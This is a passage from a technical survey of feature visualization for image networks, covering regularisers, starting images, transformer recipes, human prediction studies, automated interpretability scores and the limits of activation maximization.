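The preference may also be specific to this layer. *SALVE* got its golf-ball image with a total variation penalty. Its autoencoder worked on the final pooled layer of a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on only ten classes, and its strongest features each corresponded closely to one class. Visualizing such a feature is much like visualizing a class logit, so it is too early to conclude that SAE features in general should have no total variation penalty.

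The number of steps mattered as much as the penalties. A learning rate of 0.001 did not converge within 200 steps. At 0.05, 100 steps were enough, and 1,000 or 2,000 brought back high-frequency artefacts. These results make sense because the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps roughly limits how far Adam can move each value under a steady gradient. For 0.001 and 200 steps, the limit is 0.2, which is small for values that usually lie between −3 and 3. For 0.05, it is 5 after 100 steps, about the width of that range, and 50 after 1,000. One channel also gave a coherent image at 0.01 with 1,000 steps, where the limit is 10.

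Stronger transformations turned the muddy image of SAE feature 14 into the cable-like shape seen in its dataset examples. A light range penalty did the same without matched noise, and a light moment penalty did so with or without it. Because these three restraints are quite different, the shape is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that the regularisers helped the search escape a poor local maximum. If so, the cable image should activate the feature more strongly than the muddy one when the network processes both without penalties or transformations. If the muddy image activates it more strongly, the regularisers have selected the more readable of two patterns that the feature responds to, and a researcher should report both.

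### Activation beside the normal range

An activation of 14.3 means little until we know what the unit does on ordinary inputs. Szokalski and Modrzejewski give both figures for three of their main examples:

| Unit | Normal activation | Highest in a visualization | Content of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw channel 25 | 3 to 5 | 14.3 | Mixed fur, eyes, noses, paws and feathers |
| Raw channel 1214 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 11.7 | Butterfly-like shapes at one time step, noise at two others |
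| SAE feature 9984 | Maximum of 3 to 4 | 10.6 | Diagonal strokes |

They conclude that the search on the raw channels raised the activation but found adversarial maxima. For the SAE feature, they count the high activation as evidence that the feature responds to diagonal composition. Yet all three visualizations reached about three times the top of the normal range (2.9, 3.3 and 2.7 times), so we can't use the activation to tell which images are adversarial. The case for the SAE feature depends on the strokes appearing across seeds and time steps, and on real images with otherwise unrelated content sharing the same diagonal arrangement.

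Channel 25 may also respond to one fairly coherent concept, "animal parts". All of its dataset examples were animals, and its visualizations showed parts of animals. The paper treats it as responding to several unrelated concepts because no single species dominates.

A low activation is easier to interpret. SAE feature 10331 produced human figures at two time steps, with activations of 6.7 and 3.4. At a third, it produced plain images that resembled the starting image, and the activation reached only 1.8. The search probably made little progress there, so those images are weak evidence of what the feature represents.

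The settings come from one layer of one model. Szokalski and Modrzejewski examined the first 30 raw channels and the first 30 SAE features, but for most comparisons they used six of each, chosen because the starting images looked promising. They judged everything by eye. They ran each unit with and without matched noise and reported the better result, which gave every unit two chances to look interpretable. The difference between the variants is large enough that it is probably real despite these problems, but the exact weights may not be reliable.

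### Starting images

Szokalski and Modrzejewski started each search from a picture that the diffusion model had generated while they added a multiple of the unit's direction to the layer's activations (steering). When they started from random noise, the search ended in noise for all twelve units they tested.

They made this comparison before tuning spectral filtering, transformations and penalties, so it doesn't show that the final recipe would also fail from noise. *SALVE* and several transformer studies start from noise. The steered start may matter more here because the run has only 100 steps.

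The starting image could supply the content of the visualization. For the diagonal feature it apparently didn't, because the steered pictures had no consistent diagonal structure and the strokes appeared only during optimisation. A weakly steered picture for raw channel 5 contained a house-like shape, but the same seed also produced that shape for unrelated channels, so it came from the seed rather than the channel. Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose steering strengths that gave the picture some structure without determining the result. At a strength of 1,000, steering raw channels produced only noise or flat colour.

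A stricter test would start the search from an image optimised to activate a different unit. If the diagonal strokes still appeared, the starting image is unlikely to have caused them.

Even a plain starting image can affect how easy the result is to read. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used the activations of Inception v3 to predict brain responses and optimised images for those predictions. For whole brain regions, they started from a uniform grey with a pixel value of 140. For voxels, the small volumes of tissue that a scanner measures, they started from black with slight noise, which they found made the content stand out more clearly from the background. With a black start, areas that hardly affect the prediction can stay dark, so readers can easily recognise them as background.

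They also decorrelated the colours for the voxel images, but did not test whether either change affected real brain responses. They did show people in a scanner images made for five whole regions. In each of two participants, four of the five regions responded more strongly to images made for them than to images made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one participant and one region for the other. Few recipes have been tested outside the network like this.

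### Recipes for vision transformers

For transformers, the choice of unit can matter more than the choice of regulariser. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues first tried to visualize the keys, queries and values, the numbers that control how patches exchange information. They got high-frequency, adversarial-looking patterns that looked much the same in early and deep layers. The same method worked on the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately and temporarily expand its 768 numbers to 3,072.

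Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the network packs too many concepts into the 768 numbers and stores them more separately in the wider layer. The diffusion-model result fits this idea, because an SAE also spreads a layer's content over more directions. If a transformer unit gives a noisy image, a feed-forward unit or an SAE feature is therefore worth trying before stronger penalties.

Their recipe combined total variation and jitter with random noise and ColorShift. The noise, with a standard deviation of 1, is added to every pixel value. ColorShift multiplies the image by a random factor between 0.37 and 2.7 and adds a random amount between −1 and 1 to each colour channel. Each optimisation step used several altered copies of the image. The printed objective adds the total variation term to the quantity being maximised, so a positive weight would reward roughness, and the sign is worth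 checking before reusing the objective.

The method was tested on 38 transformer models, and the resulting images were compared with photographs. One visualization looked like gravel, and the photograph that most activated the feature showed a lizard on a gravel road. The activation was high on the gravel and low on the lizard, which supports the interpretation that the feature detects gravel.

Later work reused parts of this recipe:

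| Work | Network | Image variables | Random changes at each step | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghiasi and colleagues | ViT-B/16 and other transformers | Pixels | Jitter, colour shift, constant noise | Total variation |
| Zhu and Cangelosi | ViT-B/16 and three convolutional networks | Fourier | Jitter, scaling, rotation | None |
| Cowsik and colleagues | Transformer that routes patches | Fourier with frequency weights | 6-pixel jitter, 10° rotation, 10% scaling, colour shift, decaying noise | Squared neighbour differences, weight 0.01 |

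Cowsik, He and Gromov (2025), in *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, studied networks in which small classifiers called routers decide which modules process each image patch. They recorded the route that a photograph's patches took, then optimised an image from noise until its patches took the same route. They ran Adam for 2,048 steps with a learning rate of 0.001.

The variance of the pixel noise falls linearly from 1 to 0. Since pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of more than half their range for the first three-quarters of the run, and it falls below 0.1 only in the last 20 steps or so. Broad shapes can still affect the routers through heavy noise, but fine detail can do so only near the end. The effect resembles a blur that weakens during the run, but the final image isn't blurred.

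The reconstructions showed a hummingbird and a dog, but yellow peppers came out pink and a black dog came out white. Cowsik and colleagues take this as evidence that the routers respond to what the objects are. A simpler explanation is the random colour shift in their method. At every step, it rescales each colour channel separately and adds an amount that is often larger than the whole range of pixel values. Little therefore pushes the search to recover the original colours, even if the routers are sensitive to them. Repeating the run without the colour shift would test this.

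Zhu and Cangelosi used the same settings for all four of their networks. MobileNet, the smallest, produced clusters of repeated ladybirds and butterflies, while the transformer's images were more diffuse and had no clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute these differences to architecture, in particular to the transformer's reliance on attention across the whole image. But the diffuse images could also mean that the settings suit the transformer less well. Searching for good settings separately on each network would help to distinguish these explanations.

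### Symptoms and first remedies

How a bad image looks often suggests what to change first. The causes below are the most likely, and several can occur together.

| Symptom | Likely causes | First remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboards | Strided layers and pooling | Small jitter, then frequency weights or light total variation |
| Noise that returns late in the run | Too many steps, or smoothing that relaxes too far | Stop earlier, or raise the final smoothing |
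| Repeated motifs | An objective summed over all positions, or a network that responds to parts anywhere | Visualize one neuron, or start at a low resolution |
| Washed-out colour | Too much total variation, range penalty or spectral filtering | Weaken the restraint added last, then try the unit without filtering |
| Oversaturation | Values outside the range seen in training | Light range penalty for latents; a sigmoid or L2 penalty for pixels |
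| Results that change with the seed | Influence of the starting image, several preferred patterns, or noisy local maxima | Run the same seeds on an unrelated unit and compare activations |
| Similar images for different units | Preferences that the units share, or a dominant prior | Subtract the average unit from the objective |

Shinkle and Lescroart used the last remedy, standardising each voxel's weights and subtracting the average over all voxels so that the search maximised what was distinctive about one voxel. The resulting image may omit features that the unit shares with the others. For example, it may contain no face if all the units respond strongly to faces.

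Repetition in a visualization may come from what the network represents rather than from the settings. Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo reconstructed photographs from two ResNet-50s trained without labels in different ways. Using the same reconstruction method, they got a single boat on the sea from one network, while the other repeated the cats in one picture and put a second boat in the sky in another. They looked at only a few pictures, but if the network is the source of the repetition, adding regularisers until the second boat disappeared would hide that.

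When results vary between seeds, the right change in settings also depends on the cause. If the same shape appears for unrelated units under one seed, it comes from the starting image. If every seed gives different noise, the search still needs stronger regularisation or a better choice of unit. If several seeds give different readable images with similarly high activations, the unit may respond to all of them, and keeping only the clearest would misrepresent what it detects.

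## Testing whether the images help people predict a unit

Well-tuned regularisation can still produce a clear image that is misleading about what a unit detects. In *Feature Visualization*, one neuron seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads until more varied images suggested that it detected fur texture. A sharper image of a head would only have made the mistake more convincing. Someone who believed the first interpretation would predict that a photograph of a fur rug would leave the neuron inactive, and would discover the error only by checking that prediction against the neuron's response.

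Researchers therefore test whether visualizations improve people's predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines an explanation's utility as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. Even a good-looking visualization has zero utility if it leaves accuracy unchanged.

### One trial

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first test of this kind on units inside a network. They used channels of GoogLeNet and made the optimised images with the 2017 settings. A typical trial went as follows:

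1. The researchers ranked ImageNet photographs by how strongly they activated one channel.
2. The participant saw nine reference images that activate the channel strongly and, on the other side of the screen, nine that activate it as little as possible. The references were either all optimised images or all photographs.
3. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the ranking.
4. The participant clicked on the photograph they expected to activate the channel strongly and rated their confidence from 1 to 3.
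5. The screen showed the correct answer.

For example, if the strong references are full of yellow and black stripes, and one new photograph shows a wasp and the other a parked car, the participant should choose the wasp. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

### Optimised images compared with photographs

In the first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with optimised images, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with no references. They were also more confident with photographs than with optimised images, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

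The second experiment had 23 participants, ten of them experts, and 80 channels. It also varied the number of references:

| Experiment and references | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First: nine strong and nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second: nine strong and nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second: one strong | 64% | 73% |

Photographs scored higher than optimised images in every layout. The score for optimised images was also less stable, falling ten points between the two experiments with the same layout. Experts did no better than other participants, so inexperience in reading visualizations doesn't seem to explain people's mistakes.

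Borowski and colleagues designed the task to be as easy as possible, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a researcher could expect in practice. The two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's response, so participants never had to tell a strong response from a moderate one.

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the images to be judged are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs. This is a good reply if the aim is to predict responses to ordinary photographs, but it is weaker if the aim is to find out which part of a photograph causes the response. The next experiment addressed this second aim directly.

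### Covering part of a photograph

Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs alone may not reveal whether a unit detects the eyes or the face. If an optimised image shows only the eyes, it should help people predict how the unit's activation changes when part of a photograph is hidden.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on 18 GoogLeNet channels. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a plain 90 × 90 pixel square covering part of it. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the channel more, so chance was again 50%.

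The experiment involved 323 crowd workers. Each of its five conditions used the answers of 50 people who had passed the attention checks:

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nine optimised images | 67% |
| Nine photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

All the references helped, but the optimised images helped no more than the others, with a utility of only 7 points. Careless answers probably don't explain the low utility, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. People also did not agree closely with one another. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was at most 0.40.

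Even without references, people could do better than chance by looking for the copy that hid less of the main object. Always picking the copy whose square covered the area with less contrast scored 63%. Part of the accuracy in this task therefore comes from knowledge of photographs rather than of the unit.

These results count against the claim that optimised images help people better understand what causes a unit to activate. But the square was 40% as wide as the image, so in many photographs of dogs it would cover the eyes and most of the face together. Someone who had learned from an optimised image that only the eyes matter would then have no advantage. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape of the square limit the test's precision.

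### Nine networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) reused the task with two different photographs and extended it to nine networks. They chose 84 units at random from each and recruited at least 63 crowd workers per network. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers.

With photographs as references, people were about 80% accurate for every network, where chance was 50%. Optimised images helped less for every network tested with them. The researchers did not make any for the transformers because they found one step in Ghiasi and colleagues' method hard to justify. Larger and newer networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and accuracy fell sharply for all of them when the task became harder.

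Optimised images helped people predict the units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 significantly better than those of the standard ResNet-50. Of the other networks tested, only GoogLeNet came close to the adversarially trained one. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial training makes visualizations more readable, and shows that people can use the improvement to make predictions. Photographs were still far more helpful, even for this network, so noise can't be the only thing that limits how helpful optimised images are.

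GoogLeNet's good result may have more to do with the visualisation settings than with the network, since Zimmermann and colleagues point out that researchers developed most of these settings on GoogLeNet. For the other networks, the team adjusted the number of steps and the term that makes the images differ from one another, so that the images reached comparable activations, but they could not revisit every other choice. Tuning the settings to each network might narrow the gap between optimised images and photographs.

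### The human study of MACO

Fel and colleagues tested MACO, which fixes an image's Fourier magnitudes to those of photographs, with a version of the task that covers part of the image. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174 for analysis. Each person saw one of four things beside the two copies: images from the 2017 Fourier method, MACO images with the transparency mask, MACO images without it, or nothing. Everyone judged 19 class units in each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT), for a total of 57 trials per person.

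The researchers ran a pilot with 42 people, placing the squares as in the 2021 study. People who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time, because the less harmful square often covered only background. In the main study, that square instead covered a different object or another part of the same object.

Fel and colleagues compared the groups by log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A difference of 0.69 means the odds are twice as high.

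| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| MACO without mask against no images | 0.92 | below 0.0001 |
| MACO with mask against no images | 0.69 | below 0.0001 |
| MACO without mask against Fourier | 0.66 | below 0.0001 |
| MACO with mask against Fourier | 0.43 | 0.005 |

MACO clearly beat both the Fourier method and the control group, which saw no visualization. The Fourier method did not differ significantly from the control, but its images may still have helped. Subtracting the figures in the table puts the Fourier group 0.26 above the control group. If the control group had been right 60% of the time, the Fourier group would have been right about 66% of the time, and the MACO groups about 75% with the mask and 79% without it. The six-point gain for Fourier would be close to the seven points found in 2021, so the two studies may agree more than their main results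 suggest.

The results are weaker evidence about deep networks than Fel and colleagues claim. The reported comparisons come from a statistical model that assumes each method helps equally on all three networks, so they don't show how much MACO helps with the ViT alone. Fel and colleagues also fitted a model that lets the benefit vary by network, and the two models scored almost the same on the standard criterion for choosing between them (11,481 against 11,482). People found the ViT hardest to predict overall, but that average includes people who saw no visualizations, so the covered photographs may have been harder too.

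All the units in this study were classes such as "peacock" and "broccoli". If a MACO image makes someone think of a peacock, they can choose the copy that shows more of the peacock without knowing anything else about the network. The study also had no group that saw photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

### The human study of VITAL

Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL, which matches an image's activations to those of selected photographs, with 58 participants and three tasks:

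| Task | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Read a class name and rate from 1 to 5 how well each visualization fits it | Recognition of a label the participant already knows |
| Look at photograph patches that strongly activate an inner neuron and rate how well each visualization fits them | Resemblance to dataset examples |
| Describe a class visualization in a word or short phrase | Recognition of a hidden label |

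VITAL did best on all three. For the free descriptions, a language model measured how close each answer was in meaning to the class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 above that of the other methods, DeepInversion and MACO. These results are good evidence that people can tell what VITAL's pictures depict. They are much weaker evidence about the units, as are VITAL's CLIP scores, because a photograph of the class would also do well.

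The task with inner neurons comes closest to measuring whether people understand a unit, but participants only had to judge whether two sets of images look alike. VITAL also has a built-in advantage, because its reference images are patches of the same kind. Participants did not have to predict an activation in any of the three tasks.

In a separate study, 42 people chose between options following the protocol of earlier prediction studies. It covered four class units and nine inner neurons of ResNet50:

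| Method | Class units | Inner neurons |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.24% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | Not applicable |
| MACO | 92.86% | 88.89% |
| Fourier | 90.48% | 87.30% |

The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for the class units and 126 for the inner neurons. If those are the counts, VITAL's lead over MACO is three answers for the classes and eight for the neurons, which is too few to be confident about.

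Görgün and colleagues don't report a control group that answered without visualizations. This is a serious gap because people in the MACO pilot scored 83% without any images. If people could have answered 85% of the inner-neuron questions correctly unaided, VITAL's utility on those questions would be only about 10 points.

### Selection for readability

Researchers have mostly kept the regularisers whose pictures they liked. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel write that the field refined the method to produce the best-looking visualizations, and Borowski and colleagues describe it as partly art and engineering. The 2016 generator method's developers, for example, openly chose its settings by eye. Published images are therefore readable partly because of how people chose the method, so their readability is poor evidence that the unit itself detects something readable.

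A made-up example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a unit detects nothing a person could name, but each setting has a 10% chance of producing a picture that resembles an object by chance. After 20 independent settings, the chance of at least one such picture is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Real settings are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the researcher would still tend to keep the misleading picture.

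In the first experiment, people judged photographs they had never seen with 82% accuracy when they had the optimised images, and were close to chance without them. The images must therefore carry information about the units, so their readability cannot come only from the researchers' taste.

Borowski and colleagues also checked whether published examples are easier to interpret than typical units. Nine of their first 45 channels had been picked by hand because they looked interpretable. People predicted these slightly more accurately than randomly chosen channels, but the difference was not significant. This is some reassurance that hand-picked units aren't misleading, although nine channels are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The comparison doesn't test the choice of regularisers, because the images for both groups used the same ones.

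Prediction tests can also miss some of what a regulariser removes. If a unit responds both to fur and to a faint pattern that people can't see, a picture showing only fur may be enough for people to identify which photograph activates the unit more. The picture would then score well despite leaving out the pattern.

### What photographs can hide

Defenders of optimised images reply that dataset examples can hide which part of a photograph a unit responds to, as with the bird on the branch. This is right in principle, but the experiments so far have been poorly suited to testing it.

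In the task with two photographs, the references and the new photographs both come from ImageNet, where eyes and faces nearly always occur together. If a unit detects eyes but a participant concludes from the references that it detects whole faces, the participant will still choose the right photograph. Reference photographs therefore rarely score worse on this test for failing to separate features that occur together, which optimised images are supposed to do.

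Covering part of the photograph can separate features that occur together, and in that test people did only as well with optimised images as with photographs. This is the most relevant evidence on whether optimised images better reveal what causes a unit to respond, and it is negative. But a large square can cover several features at once. A more precise test would use one picture of a dog's face with only the eyes painted over and another of the eyes alone. If the unit detects eyes and optimised images do reveal causes better, people who had studied them should do better than people who had studied photographs.

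Dataset examples are currently the better starting point for predicting a unit's response to ordinary photographs. Optimised images are more useful for suggesting what might cause the response, which a researcher can then test by editing a photograph. Researchers often show both kinds together, but in the 2021 experiment the mixture did no better than either kind alone.

### Automated judges

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replace the participants with a program in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The program is given the same kind of trial, with two sets of reference images and two new images, and estimates the probability of choosing correctly. The average of these estimates over many trials is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

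The score correlates well with the human results from 2023. According to the project's website, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, it also reproduces the ranking of the networks in that study. The workshop paper of the same title reports another experiment with people, which tested the score's predictions.

A similar approach is now common for sparse autoencoder features, but with text instead of images. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes, a language model writes a description of what activates a feature, and a scoring system then measures how well the description helps in prediction tasks. One such system, Delphi, cut the cost by a factor of about 150 compared with an earlier method based on GPT-4. Because these scores are for written descriptions, a high score doesn't show that an optimised image of the same feature would help people predict its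 activations.

The human studies compared complete methods, such as MACO with the Fourier method, so they don't show how much jitter or a frequency penalty contributes on its own. If a program replaced the human judges, a researcher could measure these effects by changing one setting at a time across thousands of units.

Researchers might then start choosing regularisers by score, as they once did by how the images looked. If the judge is a neural network, it may also respond to adversarial patterns that people can't see, so the highest-scoring recipe could produce images that people find useless. Researchers would still need to test a new recipe with people, including a group that sees photographs and a group that sees no references.

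## Testing whether the network processes the images like photographs

The human studies measure what people learn from a visualization, but they don't show how the network produces the high activation. An "airliner" logit may respond to a photograph because earlier layers have detected wings and engines, but to an optimised image because many weak, unrelated responses add up. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) check for this by comparing the activations inside the network for both kinds of image.

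### The path check

They used GoogLeNet (under its other name, Inception-V1) and visualized class logits, because it is clear what a class logit ought to detect. For one class and one layer, the check works as follows:

1. Run photographs of the class through the network and record all the layer's activations.
2. Correlate the activations for pairs of these photographs. The average is the upper reference, $s_{\text{same}}$.
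3. Correlate the activations for these photographs with those for photographs of other classes. The average is the lower reference, $s_{\text{diff}}$.
4. Correlate the activations for the class's visualizations with those for its photographs. The average is $s_{\text{vis}}$.
5. Rescale the result so that the lower reference becomes 0 and the upper reference becomes 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

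If the correlation in some layer is 0.30 between two cat photographs, 0.20 between a cat photograph and a pizza photograph, and 0.22 between a cat visualization and a cat photograph, the score is 0.2.

The correlation is Spearman's, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their sizes. If three neurons have activations of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 on one image and 10, 40 and 90 on another, the correlation is 1. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity led to the same conclusion.

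Comparing all the validation photographs in all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years. Geirhos and colleagues therefore drew ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each, and computed a sample of the comparisons. They made the visualizations with Lucent and its standard jitter, scaling and rotation, so the images were regularised in the ordinary way.

### Results by layer

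The score stayed close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers. In these layers, the activations for a cat visualization resembled those for a cat photograph no more than the activations for a photograph of a flower or a pizza did. The score rose in the last third. Some rise is unavoidable, because the search maximises a logit that the network computes from the last of these layers.

The low scores in the earliest layers mean little, because photographs of the same class often share few edges and colours, so the two references can be almost equal. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the references differed by less than 0.01, but in layers just above that limit a tiny change in correlation still changes the score a lot. They also accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in its low-level features. Their main objection concerns the later layers that detect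 parts of objects, where a good visualization of a cat should produce some of the same activations as a photograph of a cat.

One possible explanation is that the network treats any unfamiliar picture differently. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the references with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet, and NINCO, which has none of them. Even for NINCO, activations for photographs of the same class were much more similar to each other than activations for visualizations were to those for ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar subjects alone therefore don't explain the result. But NINCO still consists of photographs, and they acknowledge that optimised images may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

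They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence comes from ten class logits in one network, and they expect other networks might give different results. They also call the check necessary but not sufficient. If a unit detects grass and its visualization shows a realistic cow standing on grass, the image would pass the check but still mislead people about the unit. Real photographs that strongly activate a unit pass the check by definition.

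### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it to make its visualizations misleading while barely changing its accuracy. This led them to ask when a visualization is guaranteed to be reliable.

They treat a unit as a function whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. They also assume a perfect visualization method, which returns the function's lowest and highest outputs and the inputs that produce them. They then ask how well anyone could use this information to predict the output for other inputs.

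A simple example shows the difficulty. Let $x$ be the share of an image that fur covers, and take two units with activations

$$f(x) = x^{10}, \qquad g(x) = 1-(1-x)^{10}.$$

Both have an activation of 0 without fur and 1 when fur fills the image, so they have the same visualizations. They differ everywhere in between:

| Share of fur | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.0000001 | 0.89 |
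| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who has seen only the visualizations must make the same prediction for both units, so for an image that is half fur, the prediction will be wrong by about 0.5 or more for at least one of them. Always guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation does as well, because it is never wrong by more than half the range.

The theorem extends this to much larger families of functions. For any prediction rule and any function in the family, another function in the same family has the same extremes and makes the rule wrong by at least half the range. This holds for neural networks in general, even if we know that training has minimised the network's error on some data. It also holds for monotonic functions (always rising or always falling) and functions made of linear pieces.

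We can guarantee better predictions if we know more about the function. If we know that it is convex (curving upwards everywhere), the theorem guarantees an error of a quarter of the range instead of half. A strict enough limit on how fast the activation can change also helps. For example, if the minimum is 0 at $x = 0$, the maximum is 1 at $x = 1$, and we know that the slope never exceeds 1, the function must be a straight line, so we can predict it exactly. If the limit is 2, no rule is guaranteed to do better than predicting the midpoint. Adversarial training tends to reduce how fast a network's activations change, which may be another reason to trust visualizations of adversarially trained networks more.

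Of the families they examined, only constant functions and straight lines in one variable allow exact prediction in every case. Even a weighted sum of two inputs can be ambiguous. For example, $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ are both lowest at (0, 0) and highest at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) their values are 0.9 and 0.1.

Here a regulariser makes the visualization more informative. If we subtract the L2 penalty $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the best inputs become (0.45, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.45), which are half the weights. Geirhos and colleagues make the same general point in a remark on linear functions. The argument depends on knowing that the unit is linear, so it doesn't carry over to deep units.

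The theorem is about what can be guaranteed, so it doesn't contradict the finding that people often predict units' responses correctly. It shows that every unit has a misleading counterpart, but not that ordinary training would produce one. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but they leave open how often this happens. The photographs that activate a unit most have the same limitation, since they too show only one end of its range. In the fur example, a few photographs with moderate amounts of fur would be enough to distinguish the units.

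They also looked for a link between simplicity and interpretability in 84 GoogLeNet units. They started the optimisation from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps tended to be easier for people to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36, $p = 0.001$). The straightness of the whole optimisation path showed no such relationship (0.02, $p = 0.86$). They call the evidence very preliminary.

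### Exaggerated images

The path check assumes that a good visualization should activate the network much as a photograph does. But a caricature can help us recognise a face because it exaggerates some features and leaves out others. A visualization might similarly be useful because it contains what a unit detects in a stronger form than any photograph.

Simply making everything stronger wouldn't lower the score, because correlation ignores overall scale. If a visualization doubled every activation in a layer, its correlation with the photograph would stay the same. Exaggerating only the features that matter would lower it, as in this made-up layer of a network that recognises airliners:

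| Channel | First photograph | Second photograph | Visualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Engine | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Sky | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cloud | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two photographs have a Pearson correlation of 0.85, while the visualization has a correlation of 0.27 with the first. If the logit depends only on wings and engines, the visualization is still the better explanation, because it leaves out the sky. The path check gives higher scores to images that reproduce whatever usually accompanies the object.

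The largest layer in the check has 802,816 values, so the comparison also treats each position separately. A visualization that repeats a wing across the whole image will therefore match a photograph of a single aircraft poorly, even if both activate the wing channel.

These objections explain why a good visualization might score well below 1, but they don't fully explain a score near 0. In the made-up layer, a photograph of a dog on grass would match the airliner photographs even less well than the visualization does, so the visualization would score somewhere between the two references. If GoogLeNet's visualizations contained strong versions of the right parts, we would expect at least some similarity in the layers that detect parts. The low scores suggest that something else contributes to the activation, although a few important channels could be hard to detect among thousands of others.

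A fairer check would sum each channel over all positions, then weight it by its influence on the target unit. If the similarity stayed near 0, exaggeration would no longer be a plausible explanation.

With current methods, the images may need some exaggeration to be readable. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the search once the activation matched that of the photographs, the images had much less colour contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. This fits the high activations in other work, such as the diffusion-model visualizations that reached about three times the normal range. But stopping early also leaves the image unfinished. A better test would keep optimising while holding the activation at a natural level, so that the regularisers could continue to improve the image.

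### A face area driven harder than by a photograph

Seven areas of the visual cortex offer another test, because neuroscientists already know roughly what they respond to. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* optimises images for these areas in TRIBE v2, a model that predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the cortex from the activations of V-JEPA 2, a vision transformer trained on video. Nothing in TRIBE v2's training explicitly required its face area to respond to faces.

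The search maximised the average predicted response of the target area minus the average for the rest of the cortex. Without the subtraction, it tended to find images that activated many areas at once. The search used the greyscale 64 × 64 Fourier set-up described earlier, which excludes waves above 32 cycles per image before the final sigmoid. It also applied a small penalty on the strength of the waves. It did not use a generator, which could have supplied a face. Each area had five runs of 3,000 steps with the same settings.

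For the face area, all five runs produced facial features such as eyes, noses and mouths. The best image had a much higher predicted response than the comparison images:

| Image | Predicted response of the face area |
|---|---|
| Optimised image | 0.339 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Random noise, average of five images | −0.020 |

The optimised image produced a predicted response about four times as large as the photograph's, or 3.6 times if we measure both from the noise level. This response was well outside the range for the natural images used for comparison, but the optimised image still showed the right kind of object.

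The other areas gave mixed results. From V1 to V4, four areas that process increasingly complex patterns, the shapes in the images became larger and more organised. The image for the motion area MT had streaks like those in a photograph of a moving scene, although the search could optimise only a still image. The image for the place area had straight lines that are hard to recognise as a building or landscape. Five of the seven images activated their own area most, but V2's image activated V1 slightly more than V2 (0.158 against 0.138), and V3's image activated V4 more than V3 (0.251 against 0.179).

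Because all seven areas had the same regularisers, the differences between the images must come from the targets. This is a better control than a single attractive picture. The other controls are weak. The factor of four depends on one photograph, and the strongest of several thousand face photographs might come much closer to the optimised image. The researchers also knew each image's target area when they interpreted it. In the published grid, they replaced one face image with the clearest face the method had produced, though another image had higher activation. Since they report facial features in every run, the main finding probably doesn't depend on that replacement.

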